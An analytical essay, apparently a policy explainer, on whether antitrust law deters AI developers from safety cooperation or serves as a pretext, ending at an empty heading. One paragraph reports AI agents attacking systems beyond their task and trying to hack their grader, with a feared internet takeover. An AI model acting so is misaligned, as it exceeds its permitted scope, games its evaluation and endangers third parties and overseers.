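# Does Antitrust Law Stop AI Developers from Cooperating on Safety, or Serve as an Excuse?

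## Antitrust law and the agreements AI developers might make

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that rival AI companies could discuss slowing down, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Two days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company did not intend to wait for a waiver, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

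Antitrust law protects competition between businesses. Its premise is that buyers get better and cheaper products when sellers have to outdo one another, so courts are suspicious of agreements between rivals. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI are AI developers, meaning companies that build the most capable general AI models, and they compete for many of the same customers. Leaders of some of these companies say that antitrust law keeps them from working together to make AI safer. Critics reply that the law already permits most useful cooperation, and that the complaint hides commercial motives.

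### What Section 1 forbids

The dispute centers on Section 1 of the federal Sherman Act of 1890, which outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court has long read this phrase as covering only unreasonable restraints. A literal reading would cover most of commerce, since any contract restrains the people who sign it. A plaintiff has to prove that separate businesses made an agreement and that the agreement restrained competition unreasonably.

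A company that acts alone does not breach Section 1. If one developer looks at its own test results and holds a model back for six months, it has agreed on nothing with anybody, however much its rivals may welcome the decision. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, reaches the same conclusion about developers that each decide for themselves to pause under public pressure: this raises little concern, because the key element of a Section 1 case is missing. (Section 2 of the Sherman Act does apply to single companies, but it concerns monopolies.)

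Courts can infer an agreement from messages, meetings and conduct, even without a signed document. Matching behavior alone is not enough. Two gas stations on the same corner may watch each other's signs and charge the same price for years without breaking the law, as long as neither has made a commitment to the other. Cases between silent matching and a signed contract are harder to decide, and public talk among AI developers about slowing down could be one of them.

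In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence before it does, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) distinguishes the two parts of this promise. A commitment only to stop competing might count as one company's own decision, but the other project would presumably have to accept assistance, and the charter provides for "case-by-case agreements". If OpenAI put the clause into effect, a court might well find an agreement between competitors to limit what they produce.

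### The rule of reason and the per se rule

Courts judge most agreements between businesses under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. Usually, the plaintiff must first show that the agreement has harmed competition in some market, for instance by raising prices or lowering quality. The defendants must then show how it helps competition. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit in a less restrictive way, or that the harm outweighs the benefit. These cases require economic evidence and a lot of time, and defendants often win.

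Under the per se rule, courts condemn a small group of agreements without examining their reasons or effects, so a plaintiff need only prove that the agreement existed. The best-known example is price fixing, and the group also includes agreements between rivals to divide up customers or territories. Judges have seen enough of these agreements to presume that they are harmful, and a defendant cannot justify one by arguing that the price was fair or the motive good.

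Output restrictions usually belong in the same group. An output restriction is an agreement between rivals to make, develop or release less than they otherwise would. It has the same effect as price fixing. If every baker in a town agrees to bake half as many loaves, the price of bread goes up even if the bakers never discuss prices. As Felstead recounts, the Supreme Court wrote in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that courts "ordinarily" condemn both price fixing and output restrictions as illegal per se because they are so likely to be anticompetitive.

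The word "ordinarily" allows exceptions, and this case was one. It concerned limits that the body governing US college sports had placed on televised football games. The Court applied the rule of reason because teams cannot offer a league at all without agreeing on some things, but it still struck the limits down. A lawyer for AI developers could argue that their product also needs some agreed restraint. However, a company can sell an AI model without any help from its competitors, and the sports argument depends on the fact that a team cannot play a match by itself.

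An agreement that escaped the per se rule could still be unlawful under the rule of reason, which counts benefits to competition, and safety may not be one. The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). An engineers' association had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court called this defense "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided that competition serves the public, and that an industry could not ask judges to decide otherwise for its own trade.

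Specialists disagree about how much of a problem that precedent is for AI developers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects short opinions from unnamed antitrust experts. One objects to any weighing of lost competition against safety, partly because the engineers' case arguably rules it out. Another thinks the rule of reason can handle the legitimate cooperation that developers need at present. Both could be right about different agreements. A developer that wants to defend an agreement under the rule of reason will do better to describe its effects in terms of competition. Hua and Belfield (2021) give examples in *AI & Antitrust*, a study centered on European law, where they argue that cooperation can help innovation, make products work together and raise consumers' trust in AI. These benefits to buyers in a market fit the test more easily than a lower risk of catastrophe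 does, though that benefit is much larger.

### Who can act against a violation

Four kinds of enforcer can take action over an unlawful agreement in the United States.

- The Justice Department enforces the Sherman Act directly. It can sue, and it can prosecute the worst violations as crimes.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an independent agency, brings civil cases under its own statute, which reaches anything that would violate the Sherman Act.
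- State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the states, can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents. Most can also use antitrust statutes of their own state.
- Private plaintiffs, such as customers or competitors, can sue for the harm they have suffered, and a winner receives treble damages, or three times the proven loss. Four consumers brought such a case on September 18, 2026. As Stan reports, they accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products.

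A promise from one potential plaintiff does not bind the others. Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which it responds to a plan they have not yet carried out, and they can ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. Several of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce collection recommend these tools. A favorable letter from the Justice Department would be worth having, and a court might later give it some weight, but state attorneys general and customers could still sue.

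Company leaders favor the word "waiver". If it means a federal agency's promise not to sue, a waiver would therefore remove only part of the risk. Only Congress could remove all of it, by passing an antitrust exemption, a statute that takes defined conduct outside antitrust law. The statute would have to override state antitrust laws as well as federal ones.

No American statute would bind foreign authorities either. Article 101 of the European Union's founding treaty, a close counterpart to Section 1, prohibits agreements that restrict competition but exempts some whose efficiencies make up for the restriction. Hua and Belfield note that the prohibition applies to any foreign company with customers in the EU, and that fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. The EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004, as Constantin notes, so developers can no longer get a particular agreement cleared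 in advance. They have to assess their own plans and risk being wrong.

### What the developers might agree on

"Safety cooperation" covers a wide range of conduct, and people on both sides of the dispute often don't say which conduct they mean. The proposals fall into six kinds.

- Sharing test results. OpenAI and Anthropic carried out a joint safety evaluation in 2025, using models that they had already released to the public.
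- Joint research. Several developers could build a model together whose only purpose is to try out new safety tests.
- Common standards. Developers could settle on one way to measure whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, so that outsiders could compare the results.
- Sharing data on attackers. A developer that catches a criminal group using its model to write malicious software could tell the others how the group works and which accounts it uses.
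- Joint delay of a release. Two developers whose new models are very good at finding security flaws could agree that neither will sell its model until the makers of common software have had a month to repair their products.
- A coordinated pause. Developers could agree to stop or slow the development or release of AI models together, for example by halting all training of models above a certain size for six months.

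Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out a more detailed version of the pause in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). Under their scheme, which Felstead summarizes, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and the other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models while someone investigates the danger and finds a way to reduce it. Everyone resumes once the models meet safety thresholds fixed in advance. The scheme's variants range from purely voluntary pauses to a formal contract.

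Developers can do some of these things directly with one another or through a go-between. The main go-between is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023 through which several large AI developers share safety information. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) thinks the Forum is well suited to setting general principles and exchanging some information. He thinks deeper work, such as making binding commitments and pooling expertise, is easier when companies deal with each other directly.

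### Why they would want to

Part of the case for cooperation is that several companies know more than one. A team that wrote both the model and the tests may miss faults that another team would catch, and other companies can learn from one company's near miss if they hear about it. Felstead gives these kinds of reasons for joint testing and for sharing incident reports. They would hold even if AI developers were not in a hurry.

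Developers need a further reason to agree to a joint delay or a coordinated pause, and the race between them provides one. In "The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield describe the race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each believes it is better off not cooperating.

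Suppose two developers have each finished a model and could spend three more months testing it. If both test, neither gains an advantage over the other. If only one does, its rival spends those months winning customers. Each developer therefore reasons that it should release at once, either to gain a lead over a rival that is testing or to avoid falling behind one that isn't. As a result, both end up with less safety than they would have chosen together. An agreement could prevent this, as long as each expects the other to keep it.

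Developers say this describes their position. The Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's policy research arm, wrote in 2026 that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" and do little else, and that Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. According to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, more than 1,100 people, including Amodei, signed a 2026 statement arguing that competitive pressure prevents any single company or country from slowing down by itself. Senior scientists from OpenAI and Meta also signed it.

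The people who made these statements have an interest in the answer, and it is comfortable for a company to believe that its competitors left it no choice. Behavior is better evidence but harder to interpret. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all developers to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead attributes this to developers' lack of confidence that the others would follow. That may be right, but developers would also have kept training if they saw no need for a pause or preferred the revenue.

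Competition can also encourage safety. Hua and Belfield observe that companies can suffer severe commercial harm when they fall short of the public's expectations, as Facebook did in the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of users. A developer may well profit from a reputation for care. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls this a "race to the top", and the first step of his plan relies on it. In that step, Anthropic commits to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, without waiting for other developers to do the same. In the second step, developers in democratic countries would set common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Amodei calls some forms of this coordination "legally challenging".

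The two steps differ in whether they involve an agreement, which Section 1 requires. One company can give evaluators access without an agreement among rivals. It cannot solve a collective action problem that way, because each developer needs some assurance about what the others will do. Felstead applies this point to the details of a pause. Commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties for defectors would make a pause more likely to hold, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove that the developers had an agreement and what its terms were.

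## How to tell a real deterrent from an excuse

A developer that stays out of a safety agreement usually has more than one reason, and a legal reason sounds better in public than a commercial one. Outsiders cannot see which reason executives believe, but they can use evidence to assess what the developer would do if the legal risk disappeared and everything else stayed the same.

### Four quantities

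Suppose a developer's rivals invite it to join an agreement, such as one to delay their next models by three months. Its decision depends on four quantities, all measured in the same unit.

- B is the benefit the developer expects from the added safety. It covers only what the developer cares about. Most of the people whom an agreement might save from a catastrophe are not its customers or shareholders, so B can be far smaller than the benefit to the world.
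- C is the business the developer gives up by keeping the agreement. It includes sales lost to companies that never joined. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, American developers fear that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China.
- D is the loss the developer expects from cheating: the chance that a rival secretly breaks the agreement, multiplied by the damage this would do.
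- L is the antitrust cost the developer expects. It includes legal fees and managers' time as well as any damages.

The developer joins if B − C − D − L is greater than zero.

L can be large even if the developer would probably win in court. Felstead describes how a company's chief lawyer has to decide whether a project is worth years of litigation. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when companies give up lawful conduct because its legality is uncertain or expensive to defend. A critic who shows that an agreement is probably lawful therefore shows that L is smaller than developers suggest, but not that it is zero.

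Antitrust law is a binding constraint if removing it alone would make the cooperation happen. In terms of the four quantities, the sum is negative with L and positive without it. The term comes from economics, where the Growth Lab at Harvard University uses it for whichever missing ingredient most limits a country's growth. A country may have both bad schools and bad roads, but better schools will do little for its exports if factories can't get their goods to a port.

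### Worked cases

The numbers in the table are invented, and only the arithmetic matters.

| Situation | B | C | D | L | Sum | Sum without L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust decides | 10 | 6 | 3 | 2 | −1 | +1 |
| Lost business decides | 10 | 12 | 3 | 2 | −7 | −5 |
| Two obstacles | 10 | 8 | 4 | 3 | −5 | −2 |
| Pretext | 10 | 12 | 3 | 0 | −5 | −5 |

When C is 6, antitrust law is a real deterrent. The developer stays out because of L and would join if Congress passed an exemption.

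When C is 12, the fear of a lawsuit is just as real, but it doesn't change the developer's decision. The developer would stay out anyway because it would lose too much business by joining. Its chief executive could truthfully say that the company worries about antitrust law, but not that it would join if the law allowed it.

When there are two obstacles, an exemption alone leaves the sum at −2. A perfect way of catching cheats would remove D, but without an exemption the sum would still be −1. It reaches +2 only with both. A developer in this position could ask for an exemption in good faith, receive it and still not join.

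A pretext is a publicly stated reason that isn't the speaker's real one. In the last row, the developer believes that L is close to zero but cites antitrust law anyway. Its public conduct is the same as that of a developer with a real fear and a C of 12, since neither would join even with an exemption. Internal emails or legal memos could show which developer has the real fear. The difference hardly matters to a legislator deciding whether an exemption would achieve anything.

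Pretext in this strict sense is hard to believe for a coordinated pause. Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, warned AI companies in April 2026 about unlawful information-sharing and collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how developers could make claims that others can check, had already told them that joint work could raise antitrust issues and that a good purpose must not provide "cover" for harming consumers. An executive who reads such warnings has reason to think L is above zero for a pause. Pretext is more plausible where the law is clearest, for example if a developer blamed antitrust law for its failure to publish its own safety tests.

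### Two opposite accusations

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Such an accusation can mean two things. Developers may not want to slow down and may be using the law as an excuse, in which case C is large. Or they may want to slow down because it would be profitable, and may be using safety to justify a cartel. In that case C is negative, because the agreement brings in business.

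Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, explains how C could be small or negative. He believes Anthropic's concern about safety is sincere, but he argues that a slowdown would also relieve the leading developers of several business problems that rapid progress has created. Amodei himself writes that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed it. An equal slowdown by all developers would preserve Anthropic's lead.

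An agreement with no safety value could have B = 0, C = −4, D = 1 and L = 5. The sum is −2, but it would be +3 without L, so antitrust law is again what stops the agreement, as Congress intended. Evidence that the law is stopping an agreement therefore doesn't show that the agreement deserves an exemption.

The two accusations also lead to opposite predictions. A developer that uses the law as an excuse will leave an exemption unused, while one that wants a cartel will use it at once. The Trump administration seems to suspect a cartel. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, it dismissed the companies' bid for a broad exemption as "moat-digging", or building an advantage that keeps competitors out.

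### Why "deterrent or excuse" is a false choice

The calculation applies to one developer and one agreement. Antitrust law could stop one company from joining an agreement while the prospect of lost revenue stops the rival it hopes to sign up. An exemption would then produce no agreement, even though the first company had told the truth about its own obstacle.

L differs between companies. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* suggests that legal review is a greater barrier for startups, which have fewer resources to spend on it. Large companies can also judge the same risk differently. Amodei wrote that certain safety conversations needed a waiver. Days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, as Stan reports. The two men may have meant different conversations,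 but if they meant the same ones, L was not large enough to prevent them.

D depends on who the rival is. Fortune (2026) describes a feud between Altman and Amodei, who refused to hold hands for a group photo at a summit. Feuding leaders may expect each other to break promises, although these two leaders' companies have tested one another's models.

Whether antitrust law is a real deterrent depends on the kind of agreement as much as on the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he still wants to slow it down. By his own account, then, antitrust law is not what keeps Anthropic from a complete halt, though it could still keep the company from agreeing with other developers on a slower pace.

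Even inside one company, people can have different reasons for not collaborating. Lawyers estimate L, and they get blamed for a lawsuit but get little credit for helping to prevent a disaster. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' concerns as a central reason for not collaborating more. An engineer who says this may be sincere, even if the executives had no wish to collaborate anyway.

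### What each explanation predicts

*Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, by Santos and Hani, describes how economists test whether a lack of education and skills is the main constraint on a country's growth. These economists expect people to look for ways around a binding constraint, and expect results when it eases. The same reasoning gives four predictions about AI developers.

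- **Which cooperation is missing.** If antitrust law is the binding constraint, developers will already be doing most of what is legally safe, and the gaps will appear where the legal risk is high. If lost business is the binding constraint, they will also neglect cooperation that is safe in law but expensive.
- **Whether they seek protection.** Developers with a real fear will use the legal protection on offer and ask for more. Developers with an excuse will complain about the law but won't submit a concrete plan to the authorities.
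- **What they do when protection arrives.** If antitrust law was the binding constraint, cooperation will increase soon afterwards. If it was an excuse, or a real fear that changed nothing, little will happen.
- **Whether they take legal risks for profit.** Developers that are cautious by nature will be cautious everywhere. If the law is an excuse, they will accept large legal risks in profitable projects and refuse small ones in safety projects.

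None of these tests is conclusive, including whether a developer has sought legal protection. Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests, because several existing routes offer some protection. But according to Just Security, business review letters and advisory opinions often take months, which is too slow when researchers find an urgent danger. That delay is a good reason not to seek a letter about a newly discovered security flaw, but a poor one when companies have discussed a pause for years. Asking for protection can also be used against a developer. According to Stan, the consumers who sued in September 2026 present the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. Since that lawsuit, a developer's failure to ask has been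 weaker evidence of pretext than it was before.

Requests for regulation are another ambiguous sign. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more safety rules and antitrust exemptions. However, a developer facing two obstacles would have reason to ask for both measures. Felstead points out that if a law required developers to stop at certain thresholds, obeying it would plainly not be a conspiracy, so L would largely vanish. If the government enforced the law well, D would shrink too.

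The response to new protection is the most informative of the four tests, provided the protection lowers L substantially. A bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, may provide such a case. It would protect information-sharing about listed AI dangers and some joint delays. If it passes, L will fall sharply for these agreements, while C will stay about the same. A lack of new cooperation would then count against the claim that antitrust law had been the binding constraint. It would not prove pretext, since developers might still fear that others would cheat.

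The legal risks that developers take elsewhere are weak evidence on their own that antitrust is an excuse. AI developers have trained models on copyrighted books without permission and then fought the authors in court. This shows that they will accept a lawsuit for a large enough reward, which is consistent with any value of L. The comparison is informative only when the legal risks are similar in size and the company claims that the safety benefit is large and the lost business small. Antitrust risk also differs from the risk in most copyright disputes because executives can go to prison for the worst antitrust violations.

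### The overlap of legal risk and commercial cost

The agreements that carry the most legal risk also tend to lose developers the most business, because both grow with how much the developers withhold from customers. Sharing the results of a finished safety test withholds nothing, so it carries little legal risk and loses almost no business. A six-month halt to training withholds a great deal. It looks like an output restriction to a judge, and investors see half a year lost. The lack of a coordinated pause therefore doesn't show whether developers fear the law or simply want the revenue.

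Smaller cases have the same problem. The International Center for Law & Economics cites the joint evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic, which left out unreleased models, as an example of how antitrust uncertainty may limit cooperation. But unreleased models are also among a developer's most valuable secrets, and a company would hesitate to show them to a competitor even if it had no antitrust concerns.

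Better evidence comes from cooperation that is legally risky but good for business. One example is sharing information about distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another company's model to copy its abilities. American developers lose customers when Chinese companies copy their models this way, so they have a commercial reason to cooperate. Yet the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that antitrust concerns had made its members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had kept them from discussing how to counter it. Meserole speaks for companies that would benefit from legal protection, and the Just Security article that quotes him was written by people who had helped to shape the July bill. Companies may also have other reasons not to cooperate, such as reluctance to reveal customer data to a rival. Even so,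 a wish to protect revenue cannot easily explain why companies would leave their own products exposed, so this is fairly good evidence that L is above zero.

Changes in the law can also help distinguish a real deterrent from an excuse. In late 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which made the law less certain but did not change the business of AI. OpenAI and Anthropic still ran their joint tests the following year, so the legal risk was evidently not prohibitive for tests of public models. But nobody can count the projects that lawyers rejected in the same period.

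A developer can take some safety steps alone. If it refuses one, it cannot blame antitrust law and has to give another reason, such as the cost or the fear of falling behind. Giving outside evaluators access is one such step. Constantin reports that OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's offer of access a day after Amodei announced it.

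## What AI developers have said about antitrust

AI developers raised antitrust law with US regulators more than three years before Amodei asked for a waiver. At first they asked what the law allowed. In 2026 they complained that it obstructed cooperation, first on distillation and then on the pace of AI development. Each statement concerned a different kind of cooperation, so together they don't form a single continuing complaint.

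### Early requests for guidance

In June 2023, Anthropic sent comments on AI accountability to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes the company's recommendation on antitrust, that regulators "should issue guidance on permissible AI industry safety coordination". Anthropic argued that clarity "would help determine whether and how AI labs can collaborate". Neither quotation mentions a project that antitrust law had stopped.

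Anthropic's request for a clear answer counts slightly in its favor. A company that wanted to use the law as an excuse would have little reason to ask, because regulators might reply that most of what it had in mind was lawful. But the request was a sentence in a policy submission, which took little effort to write. To learn whether a particular plan was lawful, Anthropic would have had to describe the plan to the Justice Department or the FTC.

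In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested in *Governance of Superintelligence* that the leading developers could collectively agree to limit how fast AI capability grows each year. The post did not discuss antitrust law, although such a limit comes close to a textbook output restriction. The three wanted a new international organization to back the agreement, and may have assumed that governments would deal with its legality.

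Other early evidence is second-hand. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination* reports "real concerns" inside the companies that working with competitors would attract antitrust scrutiny. In March 2026, Felstead introduced his article on safety collaborations by claiming that developers want to work together to prevent a catastrophe but fear liability. But the article itself opens with evidence of a different obstacle. When Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on keeping AI systems under human control, resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a back seat to shiny products".

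Leike was describing OpenAI's own priorities. Antitrust law doesn't limit how much a company spends on its own safety work, so if he was right, OpenAI was neglecting safety for commercial reasons. His account calls for some caution because he had fallen out with OpenAI and soon joined Anthropic. It is compatible with Felstead's, since a company's lawyers can worry about joint projects while its managers put products ahead of safety. In that case, removing the lawyers' worry would achieve less than Felstead hopes.

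Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause in 2023 "made little sense back then", because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares research on those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. In terms of the four quantities, he thought B was close to zero. By this account, his reason for rejecting a pause was not a legal one, and an antitrust exemption in 2023 would not have led Anthropic to pause.

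### Distillation and the Frontier Model Forum

In April 2026 the press reported that AI developers were unsure what they could tell one another about distillation. Meserole testified that Frontier Model Forum members had not even discussed how to counter it.

Meserole's testimony about what members discussed at the Forum is stronger evidence than a chief executive's blog post, because he was well placed to know and witnesses can face prosecution for lying. But his explanation, that antitrust concerns caused the silence, depends on what the members and their lawyers chose to tell him. A lawyer may want to keep a subject off the agenda for several reasons, and antitrust is an easy one to give competitors because it doesn't imply that the company distrusts them.

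The testimony shows that people at these companies cited antitrust law, and probably that they believed in the risk, but not that they would have worked out joint countermeasures without that risk. Two members could still have talked privately despite the silence at the Forum.

### Amodei's request

During 2026, Anthropic moved toward the idea of a slowdown. The Anthropic Institute published an essay on recursive self-improvement (an AI system designing and building its own successor) that raised the possibility of a coordinated pause that outsiders could verify. Felstead replied on June 29 that antitrust law might prevent such a pause. This objection was public more than two months before Amodei asked the government for help.

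Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on the weekend of September 12. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because developers were using AI to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

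He raised the legal obstacle in the second step of his plan, the common standards and limits on pace. Some forms of this, he wrote, "will require government support". (The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments.)

*OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) quotes him as asking the government to "mediate or at least enable" the cooperation. It could do so through a standards body, with officials taking part in the coordination, or by issuing waivers, in which case officials would only promise not to challenge it. Press reports often described his request as one for a waiver alone.

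It is also unclear how broad a waiver AI developers want. Stan describes Amodei's request as a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, but Law360 reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Permission to talk would let competitors find out whether they could agree on a limit, but it would not necessarily protect them once they adopted one. Amodei may have wanted less than other companies did, or the companies may have asked for more in private than he did in public.

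### The replies, September 12 to 15

Altman replied within a day that OpenAI would match the commitment on outside evaluators. Karpf notes that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, also responded favorably. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had an interest in the other option Amodei offered the government, a standards body, because he has published his own proposal for one. But executives can support a slowdown or a standards body without claiming that antitrust law is an obstacle. Neither Musk's response nor Hassabis's proposal is evidence that SpaceXAI or Google DeepMind had turned down a safety project on legal advice.

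OpenAI set out its position over three days, and parts of it are somewhat hard to reconcile. On September 14, *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the company had asked members of Congress whether an industry-wide slowdown would be legal. The same day, Altman announced that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for an exemption or legislation. He also wrote that pacing is not stopping, according to *Sam Altman: OpenAI Won't Wait for Congress to Slow AI Down* (Constantin, 2026). In *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (ABC News, 2026), he describes AI development as "walking a narrow middle path".

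On September 15, Lehane told reporters at a briefing in Washington that OpenAI had worked with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. According to Yildirim, Lehane did not expect to need an antitrust waiver. He argued that existing law already set a precedent by letting competitors in the airline industry share sensitive information for safety purposes.

The joint work had therefore begun before Amodei published his essay, and Anthropic was part of it. Both companies in the public disagreement were cooperating, but they differed over whether they needed further permission, and perhaps over what they needed it for.

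### Whether they meant the same cooperation

The four statements describe different conduct, and only one of them clearly requires an agreement between rivals.

| Speaker and date | Conduct described | Does it need an agreement between rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September 12 | Common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress | Yes |
| Altman, September 12 | Giving outside evaluators access, as Anthropic had promised to do | No |
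| Altman, September 14 | Slowing down at OpenAI without waiting for Congress | No, if OpenAI decides alone |
| Lehane, September 15 | Joint work with two competitors on safety | Perhaps, depending on what they settled |

Lehane's precedent supports the view that he and Amodei had different kinds of cooperation in mind. Antitrust law lets airlines tell each other about a faulty part, but not agree to fly fewer planes, even if fewer flights would mean fewer crashes. The precedent helps a developer that wants to warn its competitors about a dangerous behavior in its models, but it does little for developers that want to agree to limit progress. On this reading, OpenAI needed no waiver for the work it was doing, while Anthropic needed one for the second step of Amodei's plan, so both men could be right.

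OpenAI's question to Congress also fits this reading, because a company that was sure it could lawfully join an industry-wide slowdown would not need to ask. Lehane's confidence probably applied to the work already under way, which is smaller in scope than such a slowdown.

The two companies may also have had the same conduct in mind and judged the risk differently, because the risk depends heavily on whether a court would find that an agreement existed and how it would classify that agreement.

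Lehane's statement should carry less weight because he had just disclosed weeks of joint work among competitors. Saying that such work required a waiver would have come close to admitting that OpenAI was breaking the law. Any company in that position will call its conduct lawful, whatever its lawyers have said in private. Amodei was writing about a future agreement, so he had more freedom to describe the law as an obstacle. Even so, the plaintiffs in the September lawsuit now use his words against the companies.

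The disclosure is more useful as evidence of what the companies did. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members had been too cautious to discuss countermeasures against distillation. By September, the three had been working together on safety for weeks. Congress had not passed an antitrust exemption in the meantime, so something other than the law must have changed.

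Amodei's two reasons for slowing down suggest what changed. If the speed of progress and the behavior of OpenAI's agents alarmed the other companies as much as they alarmed him, those companies expected a larger benefit from cooperation. B rose while L stayed about the same, and the sum became positive. Antitrust law would then pose a real risk, but one that these companies were willing to take once the danger seemed close. The comparison is imperfect because nobody outside the companies knows exactly what they discussed, and general conversations about safety may carry less legal risk than a joint plan to counter distillation by blocking certain customers.

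### What each speaker stood to gain

Anthropic had the most to gain from a well-designed slowdown, though the size of the gain depends on the design. Karpf notes that the company had just finished two profitable quarters in a row and was promoting an estimate that its total market could be worth $30 trillion. An equal slowdown would protect that position.

In an August 2026 post on X, archived by the newsletter The Code, a writer posting on Anthropic's behalf said the company wanted to slow only the very best models and leave companies that were catching up unconstrained. The writer argued that this "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs". As further evidence of Anthropic's good faith, the writer pointed to its support for SB 53, a California AI safety law that exempts companies below a $500 million threshold.

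This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise in September that a coordinated strategy would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", because Anthropic gives up some of its advantage if competitors may catch up while it slows down. The two statements are compatible if he meant only that Anthropic would lose less than it would by slowing down alone. Otherwise, one of them presents the plan too favorably to its audience. Critics of industry power would like to hear that the leading companies will lose some of their advantage, while investors and officials worried about China would like to hear that they won't.

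In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei argues that Anthropic can better persuade other companies to adopt safe practices when it is in the lead. This gives him both a safety reason and a commercial reason to protect the company's position. He may be sincere, but because he sees Anthropic's success as part of the solution, his sincerity would not show that a slowdown on its terms was good for competition.

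OpenAI had different interests. Its agents had caused the incident that Amodei used to argue for a slowdown, so it had a reputation to repair. According to Karpf, it was also losing to Anthropic, and a company that has fallen behind benefits if the leader slows down. However, OpenAI ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026, citing safety concerns. Curry (2026), in *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay*, points out that this could leave Anthropic more room for its own share sale. OpenAI therefore gave up more than it would have by publishing an essay, though a company that is losing ground may have other reasons to put off a share sale. The decision is also evidence of OpenAI's attitude to safety and growth, not of its view of antitrust law.

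Lehane had a political reason to play down the need for a waiver. OpenAI was backing two bipartisan proposals for federal oversight, including the FRONTIER Act, which would force the top developers to accept independent audits. The FTC chair distrusted companies that wanted both regulation and an exemption, so OpenAI would have an easier time arguing for the bills if it wasn't also asking for an exemption.

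Opponents of the waiver have interests as well. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, a smaller AI company, called the plan "a cartel by another name". Cohere would have to compete under safety standards that its larger rivals had written. But it might gain if those rivals slowed down and left smaller companies alone, as the August post proposed, so his opposition doesn't simply follow from his commercial interest. He may have doubted that the leading companies would adopt that version.

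### Statements since the lawsuit

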